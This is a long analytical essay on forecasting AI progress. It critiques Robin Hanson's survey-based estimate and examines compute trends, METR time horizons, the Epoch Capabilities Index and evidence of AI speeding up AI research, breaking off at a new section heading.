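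The sample is small and haphazard. Muehlhauser described it as people Hanson "happened to ask about AI progress", and Meese studies human vision, not machine vision. But the answers about pace are more informative than the percentages. All three reports of no change date from 2012. Kelley, Kautz and Legault dated the speed-up to between about 2011 and 2013, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to win competitions in image and speech recognition. Hanson divided by a constant rate even though his survey showed signs of a trend break.

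### Why Hanson expected a steady pace

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. His evidence was that the few most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was a jump, but thought computing had produced jumps of that size throughout the previous seventy years.

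He also thought the excitement of the 2010s resembled earlier AI booms, which he placed in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. In each, people pointed to demonstrations of things no machine had done before. Experienced researchers were less impressed, he said, because they could list the simplifications that made a demonstration possible.

Hanson attributed the steady pace to hardware. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he wrote that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, and that progress in algorithms seemed to be driven by progress in hardware. According to *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, he also believes that the computing power different tasks require follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth in computing would therefore move through the tasks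 at a steady speed.

But steady movement along that scale does not bring tasks within reach at a steady rate, because the tasks follow a bell curve, with more of them near the middle than at the edges. Suppose the share of tasks machines can do rises from 5% to 10% in twenty years. If computing keeps growing at the same rate, the share reaches 50% after about 70 more years, whereas a straight-line extrapolation gives 160 years. Hanson's own model therefore implies that progress speeds up until machines can do half of the tasks.

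### A larger survey and a much earlier date

In 2016 AI Impacts asked a larger group of machine-learning researchers nearly the same question, but without requiring twenty years of experience. The calculation is

years left = years in the subfield × (1 − share) / share

The median of the 107 usable answers was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Two thirds of the researchers said progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of Hanson's respondents who commented on pace.

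| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

Much of the gap comes from dividing by a small number. For a researcher with exactly twenty years of experience, an answer of about 12% in 2016 produces the 142-year figure, and an answer of 5% in 2012 produces 372 years. A difference of seven percentage points between two rough impressions moves the forecast by 230 years.

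A researcher's years of experience also affect the forecast if the pace has changed. Suppose a subfield covers 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 5% in the next five. Someone who was there throughout sees 10% in twenty years and expects the rest to take another 180. Someone who arrived for the last five years sees progress of one percentage point a year and expects the rest to take 90. Both describe the history they saw accurately. But newcomers may also overrate recent work, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation matters more.

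Some of the answers are inconsistent. Researchers who answered for machine learning as a whole implied human-level performance in 32 years, while those who answered for narrower subfields implied 44. If the whole field reaches human level, its subfields should have reached it by then too.

A deeper problem is that nobody defined the scale. An investor who starts with $1,000 and earns 10% a year will have about $100,000 after 48 years, a tenth of her $1 million target. Hanson's method would predict that she needs more than 400 more years, but she will reach $1 million in another 24. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may likewise expect steady exponential growth in the share of the distance covered, without calling it acceleration.

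Critics of Hanson's estimate have also calculated the computing power it implies. In the twenty years before his survey, the computing available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If every twenty years of progress at the old pace requires another thousandfold increase, 372 years require an increase by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. All the sunlight that has ever reached Earth could not power that much ordinary computing. The critics conclude that the method must be wrong, since evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation. One could reply that growth in computing will slow, which would push Hanson's date even later. But the calculation still makes it hard to believe that each equal step towards human ability needs the same multiplication of computing power.

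### Hall's analogy with aviation

J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher and futurist, argued in *The coming AI phase change* (2016) that the pace of AI could change because the field was about to attract much more effort. He compared AI with aviation. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but few people took notice until their demonstrations in France several years later, after which aviation attracted far more money and talent. By the end of the 1920s Pan American was running scheduled international flights, and by Hall's account aircraft kept improving exponentially into the 1960s. He expected AI to follow the same course once it visibly worked, with better results attracting money that would fund further improvement.

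Hall's evidence that AI was beginning to work came from the US defence department's races for driverless vehicles. The best entrant covered 7.3 miles in March 2004, and five vehicles finished a 131.2-mile course in October 2005. An academic colleague told Hall that this was no real advance, because the teams had only combined existing methods in new ways. Hall replied that most technological progress consists of such combinations. He thought companies would do more of this work than universities, where researchers had too little money and spent their time on ingenious methods for weak computers.

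Hanson had already argued that doubling the number of researchers may double the number of papers without doubling useful progress. Drug research supports his argument, since spending rose more than 300-fold while the performance metric barely improved. Hall accepted the argument about diminishing returns but thought the move to industry would change what researchers worked on, as well as how many there were.

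Aviation supports only part of Hall's analogy. The aircraft speed record rose 15% a year in the decade to 1913 but at only half that rate in the next decade, although far more money was going into aircraft by then. Growing effort can keep a technology improving for decades without making it improve faster.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, looked for other industries that had changed pace as Hall described. He thought that Hanson's claim that AI had not accelerated was one of the weakest in *The Age of Em*, and that something important had probably changed around 2006. But he was less sure that AI was approaching human intelligence any faster.

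McCluskey's examples gave mixed results. In solar cells he saw only weak signs of a change around 2007, and he didn't know whether universities had ever dominated the field. (Solar prices did fall faster after 2004, but much of that came from growing production.) Hypertext, the system of links between documents, was a clearer case. Its use grew rapidly in the early 1990s, when programmers no longer needed a big company's hardware and marketing to reach people because they could give away a small piece of code over the internet. The software had hardly improved, except that there were more documents to link to. McCluskey took this as weak evidence against faster progress towards human-level AI, because a sudden rise in adoption need not mean better technology.

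### Chess and five other domains

Computer chess has the longest continuous performance record in AI. Its metric is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference d between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 50-point lead in Elo rating gives a player an expected score of 57%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Every 50 points gained multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33, so when Elo rises steadily, those odds grow at a constant percentage rate.

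*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best chess programs had gained around 50 Elo a year for four decades, while one of its sources gave 40 a year since 1960. A leading program was rated about 2,900 in 2006, and the best are now rated around 3,600 on comparable lists, a gain of about 35 Elo a year. The comparison is rough, because the lists change their hardware and methods and the strongest programs draw most of their games with each other. But it shows no sign that chess programs improved faster in their second half-century, even though the best ones have used neural networks since 2020.

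The table gives Grace's main findings for all six domains, with chess and Go as separate rows under game playing.

| Domain | Improvement | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | Performance up 5–15% a year in recent contests | Excluded where contests fixed the hardware |
| Chess | About 50 Elo a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
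| Factoring large numbers | Record up 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Large gains in speed | About half |
| Operations research | Speed of some programs doubled yearly | Excluded by using modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy, faster in some vision tasks | Not estimated |

The estimates for hardware are noisy, but the chess figure is plausible. One common rule of thumb is that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 Elo points to a chess program's rating. If speed doubles every two years, hardware alone adds 30 points a year.

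Grace warns that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. For example, machine learning's gains can seem to diminish when measured by accuracy, but raising a translation program's accuracy from 90% to 95% removes half of its errors, while raising it from 30% to 35% removes only 7%. Her sample also favours problems whose progress people had reported, so the typical algorithm probably improved more slowly than those she studied.

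Go is a fair test of the steady trend. In 2013 and 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat professional players with a four-stone handicap. At the trend rate of one stone a year, programs would have matched professionals in 2017 or 2018. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, perhaps two years ahead of the trend, though many people at the time thought it had arrived a decade early. Hanson's view that AlphaGo fitted the historical pattern was therefore more reasonable than it may have sounded.

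### Training compute leaves its old trend

Unlike chess ratings, training compute shows a clear break. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They later extended the data back to 1959, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. In this longer record, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, close to Moore's law. The "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, are barely visible in the data.

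Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. Growth sped up around 2010 without a jump in the level of compute, and their results barely change if the new trend starts in 2012 instead.

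If training compute doubled every two years until 2010 and every 5.6 months afterwards, the formula for comparing half-centuries gives an acceleration of about 3.5 from 2006 to 2022. The range of estimates for the earlier period gives values from 2.5 to 4.1, all far above 1.

OpenAI's faster rate did not last. Its analysis implies that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, took roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days to train. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020, took about 3,600, or twice as much. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant a more than 500-fold increase. OpenAI had warned that past data could not show how long the trend would continue, but it had also thought it a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. Amodei and Hernandez had covered only about five years and had picked well-known results that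 used a lot of computing for their time. Such a short record of extreme cases easily exaggerates a trend.

The slower rate of Sevilla and colleagues held up much better. Their doubling time of 5.6 months is equivalent to growth of 4.4 times a year, and later estimates for the largest models were four to five times a year. By 2025 there were some signs of a slowdown. In *AI in 2040*, a discussion among staff at Epoch AI, the research group that tracks these data, one speaker judged that xAI had added less computing to make Grok 4 than it had used for Grok 3.

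Training compute is an input, so its acceleration does not prove that AI's performance improved faster by the same factor. Computing was no longer getting cheaper at the old pace, and OpenAI attributes most of the growth in training compute to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Hall had expected this large increase in spending.

### How the forecasts have fared

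The most impressive system Hanson saw in 2012 wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 27% of the sentences true and 8% relevant to the main event. Today's AI models can describe long videos in detail and answer questions about them, though they still make mistakes.

Progress in language differed even more from the survey's estimates. At a constant pace, Cardie's 20% implied human-level language ability in about 2093, and Kautz's 10% implied it in 2196. AI models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a demanding set of language tests, within two years of its publication in 2019. Language models now also solve most of the letter-string analogies that Mitchell used in her research, although earlier models had trouble with unfamiliar versions. These tests do not cover all of language ability, but it is hard to believe that language AI covered only another 5% or 10% of the distance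 to human level in the decade after the survey. Robots, however, still handle unfamiliar objects much worse than people do, so Dollar's and Legault's low figures look less mistaken.

Hanson's conclusion that human-level AI is at least a century away has not strictly been proven wrong, because there is no agreement that a machine has reached human level at everything. But the conclusion assumed a constant pace of progress, which has not held in several of the subfields he asked about. Chess programs did improve steadily, but he could not have predicted the change from their record, because progress in a mature program for one game is weak evidence about a new method that works on many tasks.

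His premise about hardware has held up better than his conclusion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 91% of the gains in training efficiency, extrapolated to the largest runs of 2025, to two innovations that help more as models grow. These are the transformer, a network design that can process all the words in a passage at once, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers would have gained much less from either if computing power had not grown.

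Estimates of how fast algorithms improve therefore need some caution. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the same series of models can seem to improve exponentially when compared with one older algorithm and not at all when compared with another. Some apparently independent progress in algorithms may depend on scale, as Hanson's premise suggests.

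If progress depends on hardware, however, a forecaster has to watch how much hardware researchers use. Hanson's respondents described twenty years in which training compute doubled about every two years. By 2019 OpenAI had published evidence that compute was doubling several times faster. Given his premise, Hanson should have expected faster progress, but he kept forecasting the old pace. He also compared the boom of the 2010s with earlier ones by how impressed people were, although it was unlike any of them in its use of compute.

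*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that past trends cannot constrain the future without an explanation of what drives them. This goes too far as a general rule, since steady trends in other technologies have often continued for years when nobody could explain them. But the objection is fair against Hanson's estimate, because he had an explanation and did not check whether its main input was still growing at the old rate.

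He has since made a related argument about the economy. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* compares AI with steam, electricity and personal computers, general purpose technologies ("GPTs") that took decades to have a wide effect. As with electric motors in factories, AI's wider effect could easily take decades even if its abilities improve very quickly.

The 36-year estimate from the 2016 survey is weak evidence for an earlier date. It comes from the same division on the same undefined scale, and it is smaller at least partly because most of the respondents had less experience. It does match the median answer to the survey's direct question about human-level machine intelligence, which was also 36 years from 2020. But the same people may have been optimistic both times, and other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent answers.

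Hall correctly predicted that money and industry would speed AI up. But when he wrote in 2016 that AI might be about to change pace, training compute had already left its old trend several years earlier. McCluskey noticed this and wondered why Hall called the change "coming". Hall's reasoning was weaker than his prediction, because it relied on one favourable case, aviation, and he admitted that he still didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of his growth curve.

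McCluskey was too doubtful about AI, but he was right to distinguish use from ability. The number of people using a chatbot is poor evidence of how capable it is.

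## Extrapolating AI progress from the measurements of 2025 and 2026

Hanson relied on researchers' impressions of AI progress, but forecasters can now extrapolate from two broad measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both show AI improving faster since about 2024. But the records are short, and fitting a line to different parts of the time-horizon record gives forecasts for late 2027 that differ 23-fold.

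### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI models on about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to more than twenty hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

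Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes.

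The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do. People often take it to mean how long a model can work on its own, a misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in January. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human testers started without any knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours.

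The same month, METR released a larger set of tasks, which raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), although people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions. On this set, Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729.

In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its fitting method, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks matters more, since it can often double or halve an estimate.

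In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the best models failed few of the current ones.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's index joins many benchmarks into one scale with a similar curve:

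expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

Epoch's scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful, so a rise from 130 to 150 is not a 15% improvement. Progress accelerates when models gain more points per year than before.

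In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that progress accelerated in April 2024, the same date that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds. The best score then rose by around 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. The pace has held steady, at 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch data insight from September 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checking how well each predicted the next six months. Other curves predicted better than a constant pace on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was two separate lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering.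 Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

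### Three forecasts from one record

METR's January data give three doubling times, depending on where the fitted line begins. The table shows where each would lead by November 2027, two years on from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
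| 2024 | 88.6 days | 302-fold | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, the first forecast is less than two weeks of work, the second more than six weeks and the third about 40 weeks. All three use the same starting point, the same formula and largely the same models, and differ only in how much of the past the forecaster considers relevant. All three are far above the 16 hours that METR could reliably measure.

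The other uncertainties are smaller. METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts from about 600 hours down to 120. On METR's older, smaller set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would lower the 1,600-hour forecast to about 560 hours.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with more past data, which favours the longer window. But Epoch's tests suggest that AI's trend changed in 2024, in which case the older data describe a pace that no longer applies. The 2024 window avoids that problem, but it covers only about as many years as the forecast does, so error in the measured rate adds as much uncertainty as future shocks.

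The middle window has some support from a partly independent measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days. The two measures share some strengths and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

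Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was an early test of the three rates. They implied time horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours for that date, and METR measured 12. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) suggests that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because the estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours. When METR used only tasks it had never published, the estimate fell to 7.2 hours, between the two slower forecasts.

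Later data barely changed the longer trends. Poleg, who charts METR's results, reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on data for models up to April 2026.

### Problems with the yardstick

Some of the acceleration could come from using human completion time as the scale for task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

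GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. The fits that start in 2023 or 2024 therefore include the easy stretch, while any forecast from 320 minutes starts beyond it, which might be a reason to expect slower growth. Yet the time horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which were above 30 minutes. Two noisy measurements are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to think that the fast pace came only from the easy stretch.

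Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, too many of them from its own circle. These faults would distort the estimates of AI's time horizons (the length of tasks it can do) more than the estimates of how fast those horizons are growing. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

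*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found much the same. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR's better human testers took the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested. Over two years, even a 10% error in the doubling time turns the middle forecast of 255 hours into a range of about 180 to 390 hours.

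In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of its update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the problem well: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities, but that models did worse where the work required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

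### Success rates on real research

AI companies now publish AI success rates on their own researchers' tasks, which are messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates success rates for agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours.

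METR's curve can convert these four numbers into approximate time horizons. In the table, the two groups of tasks are assumed to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

Measured at a 50% success rate, AI's progress on real research was only a little slower than METR's trend since 2023, but at 80% it was slow. The two results differ because agents' success rates rose most on long tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of minutes. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

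Naam focuses on the 80% figures. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, he puts the 80% time horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. He expected a smaller gap, since an expert working on a familiar project can be ten times as fast as METR's testers.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast dates by about 22 months, which is five doublings at 131 days each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, and the OpenAI data at 80% reliability support this. For predicting when AI can do research without a person checking it, the 80% data matter more than the 50% data.

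### Spending, power and chips

Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, spending on the largest training run must slightly more than triple annually to sustain that growth. A run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $300 billion in five years, or around 1% of US GDP.

Projecting electricity use leads to a similar conclusion. If training compute keeps growing on trend and computations per joule improve by 31% a year, the rate Koomey and Naffziger found after 2000, a training run that draws 100 megawatts today would need about 43 gigawatts in five years, nearly a tenth of average American electricity use. AI chips have improved faster than that, partly by calculating with less precise numbers, and companies can spread a run over several sites or more months. These adjustments would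 delay the limit by a few years at most. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that companies could train a model with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and it considered power and chip production the tightest limits.

The cost of using AI is rising as well. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. After another year at that rate, the median would be nearly $800,000 a day, so growth has to slow soon.

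If AI hit one of these limits, progress would slow gradually, roughly as chip progress would under a frozen research budget, and the earlier data would show no ceiling. The size of the slowdown is harder to estimate because part of the progress has come from better algorithms, which themselves depend partly on scale.

### Better training methods and what they cost

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but warns that they concentrate on those two fields, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

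Reinforcement learning also began as a tiny part of training, which let companies increase it very quickly. If it started at 1% of training compute and grew 100-fold a year while the total grew 4.4-fold, it would take up the whole compute budget after about a year and a half. From then on it could grow only as fast as the total, so the improvement rate could drop sharply even if nobody cut spending.

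The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. By his reading of OpenAI's early charts, the same gain in a model's score took either about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute or a 100-fold increase in the compute the model uses to answer. Companies could afford such increases when the starting amounts were small.

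Ord's argument fits a familiar pattern in which a new method brings a burst of progress that then fades, as happened with DNA sequencing after 2011. The argument could fail if researchers find another method that is cheap to scale up, as they did in 2024, and we can't tell from the current trend whether they will.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI models can help build their successors, a possible source of acceleration that solar panels and aircraft lacked. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models.

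Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the pace had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace doubled, it would therefore have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI.

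METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it also thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

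The public data allow a milder reading. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) replotted Anthropic's scores and found that they fit a one-time jump when Mythos, a larger family of models, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the released models alone could show a jump with no change of slope, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters because a one-time jump would raise all later forecasts by the same amount, while a steeper slope would raise them by an amount that grows over time.

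Naam offers two further explanations. Much of Anthropic's gain on public benchmarks came from catching up with competitors, which it can do only once. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training runs growing any faster. But it makes the 80% figure seem less certain.

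Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace unless something else holds research back. Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processor cores can help, also applies here. If a 12-fold speed-up of some of the work only doubles the overall pace, the remaining work must have taken about 45% of the original time. Even infinitely fast assistants would then make research only 2.2 times as fast. The remaining work could include waiting for training runs or choosing what to try next.

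METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this finding.

### When the feedback sustains itself

AI that speeds up research need not produce runaway growth, because research also gets harder. A simple model puts the two effects together:

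k = c × A^(σ − β)

Here k is the improvement rate, A is AI capability and c is a constant. β, which is unrelated to METR's β, measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. σ measures how much extra research effort greater capability provides. Progress accelerates if σ is larger than β and slows if σ is smaller.

In the table, each doubling of capability makes the same effort 20% less productive. The doubling time starts at four months, and the rows differ only in how much research effort each doubling adds.

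| Extra effort per doubling | Change in pace per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −12% | 76 months |
| 25% | None | 40 months |
| 30% | +4% | 34 months |
| 50% | +20% | 20 months |

With 10% extra effort, AI clearly helps with research, but progress still slows down. A measured speed-up therefore doesn't settle whether the feedback sustains itself. That depends on how much further the next, better model raises the pace, and Anthropic's public record is too short to show it. In the last row, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into 24 months. Something the calculation leaves out, such as a chip shortage, would have to slow them before then.

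The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, has used models of this type. One version behind its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of how capable today's models are, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Nagy's curve for information technology had the same defect.

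The project's argument for this shape is that later doublings may be easier, because a person who can do a month-long task needs few new skills to do a two-month one. That is plausible, but the data have not confirmed it. METR compared curves in March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI's 2026 test found more support for accelerating curves, but it favoured two straight lines, a pattern that predicts no further acceleration.

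Forecasters nevertheless moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, though she called for far more and better evidence. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

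These forecasts rely heavily on one company's acceleration over one year. Progress has at least been faster than the forecasters expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR measured a speed-up of about two times. But a forecast of a 2027 explosion depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, and METR's measurement doesn't show whether it will.

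### The comparison with air-speed records

In May 2026, Scott Alexander compared AI with the air-speed record in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, or S-curve, but argues that this can't be used to predict when it will flatten. Air speed rose through several generations of engine, each reaching its limit before a better one replaced it, until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next.

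His best example of a plateau predicted too early is a preprint from early 2026 that fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and predicted that they would soon level off. FAI, an American think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day and that these models kept to the exponential trend. METR does not fit S-curves to its data, because early data cannot be used to determine where the curve would level off.

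For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the assumption that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for T years, the chance that it runs for at least t more is

T / (T + t)

He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so T is seven years. The median forecast is then that the trend will last seven more years, with a 22% chance that it will end within two.

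For the air-speed record, this rule would have worked well in 1940 and badly in 1970. In 1940 aeroplanes had been getting faster for 37 years, so the rule gave a median end date of 1977, and the last record came in 1976. By 1970 the median end date had moved to 2037, although only one more record would be set. The rule predicts the longest remaining run just before a trend ends, because that is when the trend has lasted longest.

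The start date is also a problem. Alexander counts the years since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI dates the change in AI's trend to April 2024. By that dating, T was only two years when he wrote, which gives a 50% chance of another change within the next two years. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

The engineering analogy is stronger. Reasoning models resemble a new generation of engine, since they started a separate and steeper trend, and the next gain may likewise depend on a method nobody has invented yet. But demand is different. Each doubling of an airliner's speed saved passengers fewer hours than the one before, whereas doubling the length of task that AI can do reliably may save an employer more supervision each time. OpenAI's researchers told the company that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their AI agents for three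 months, and Concorde never had such strong demand from its customers.

### Mechanisms with and without a precedent

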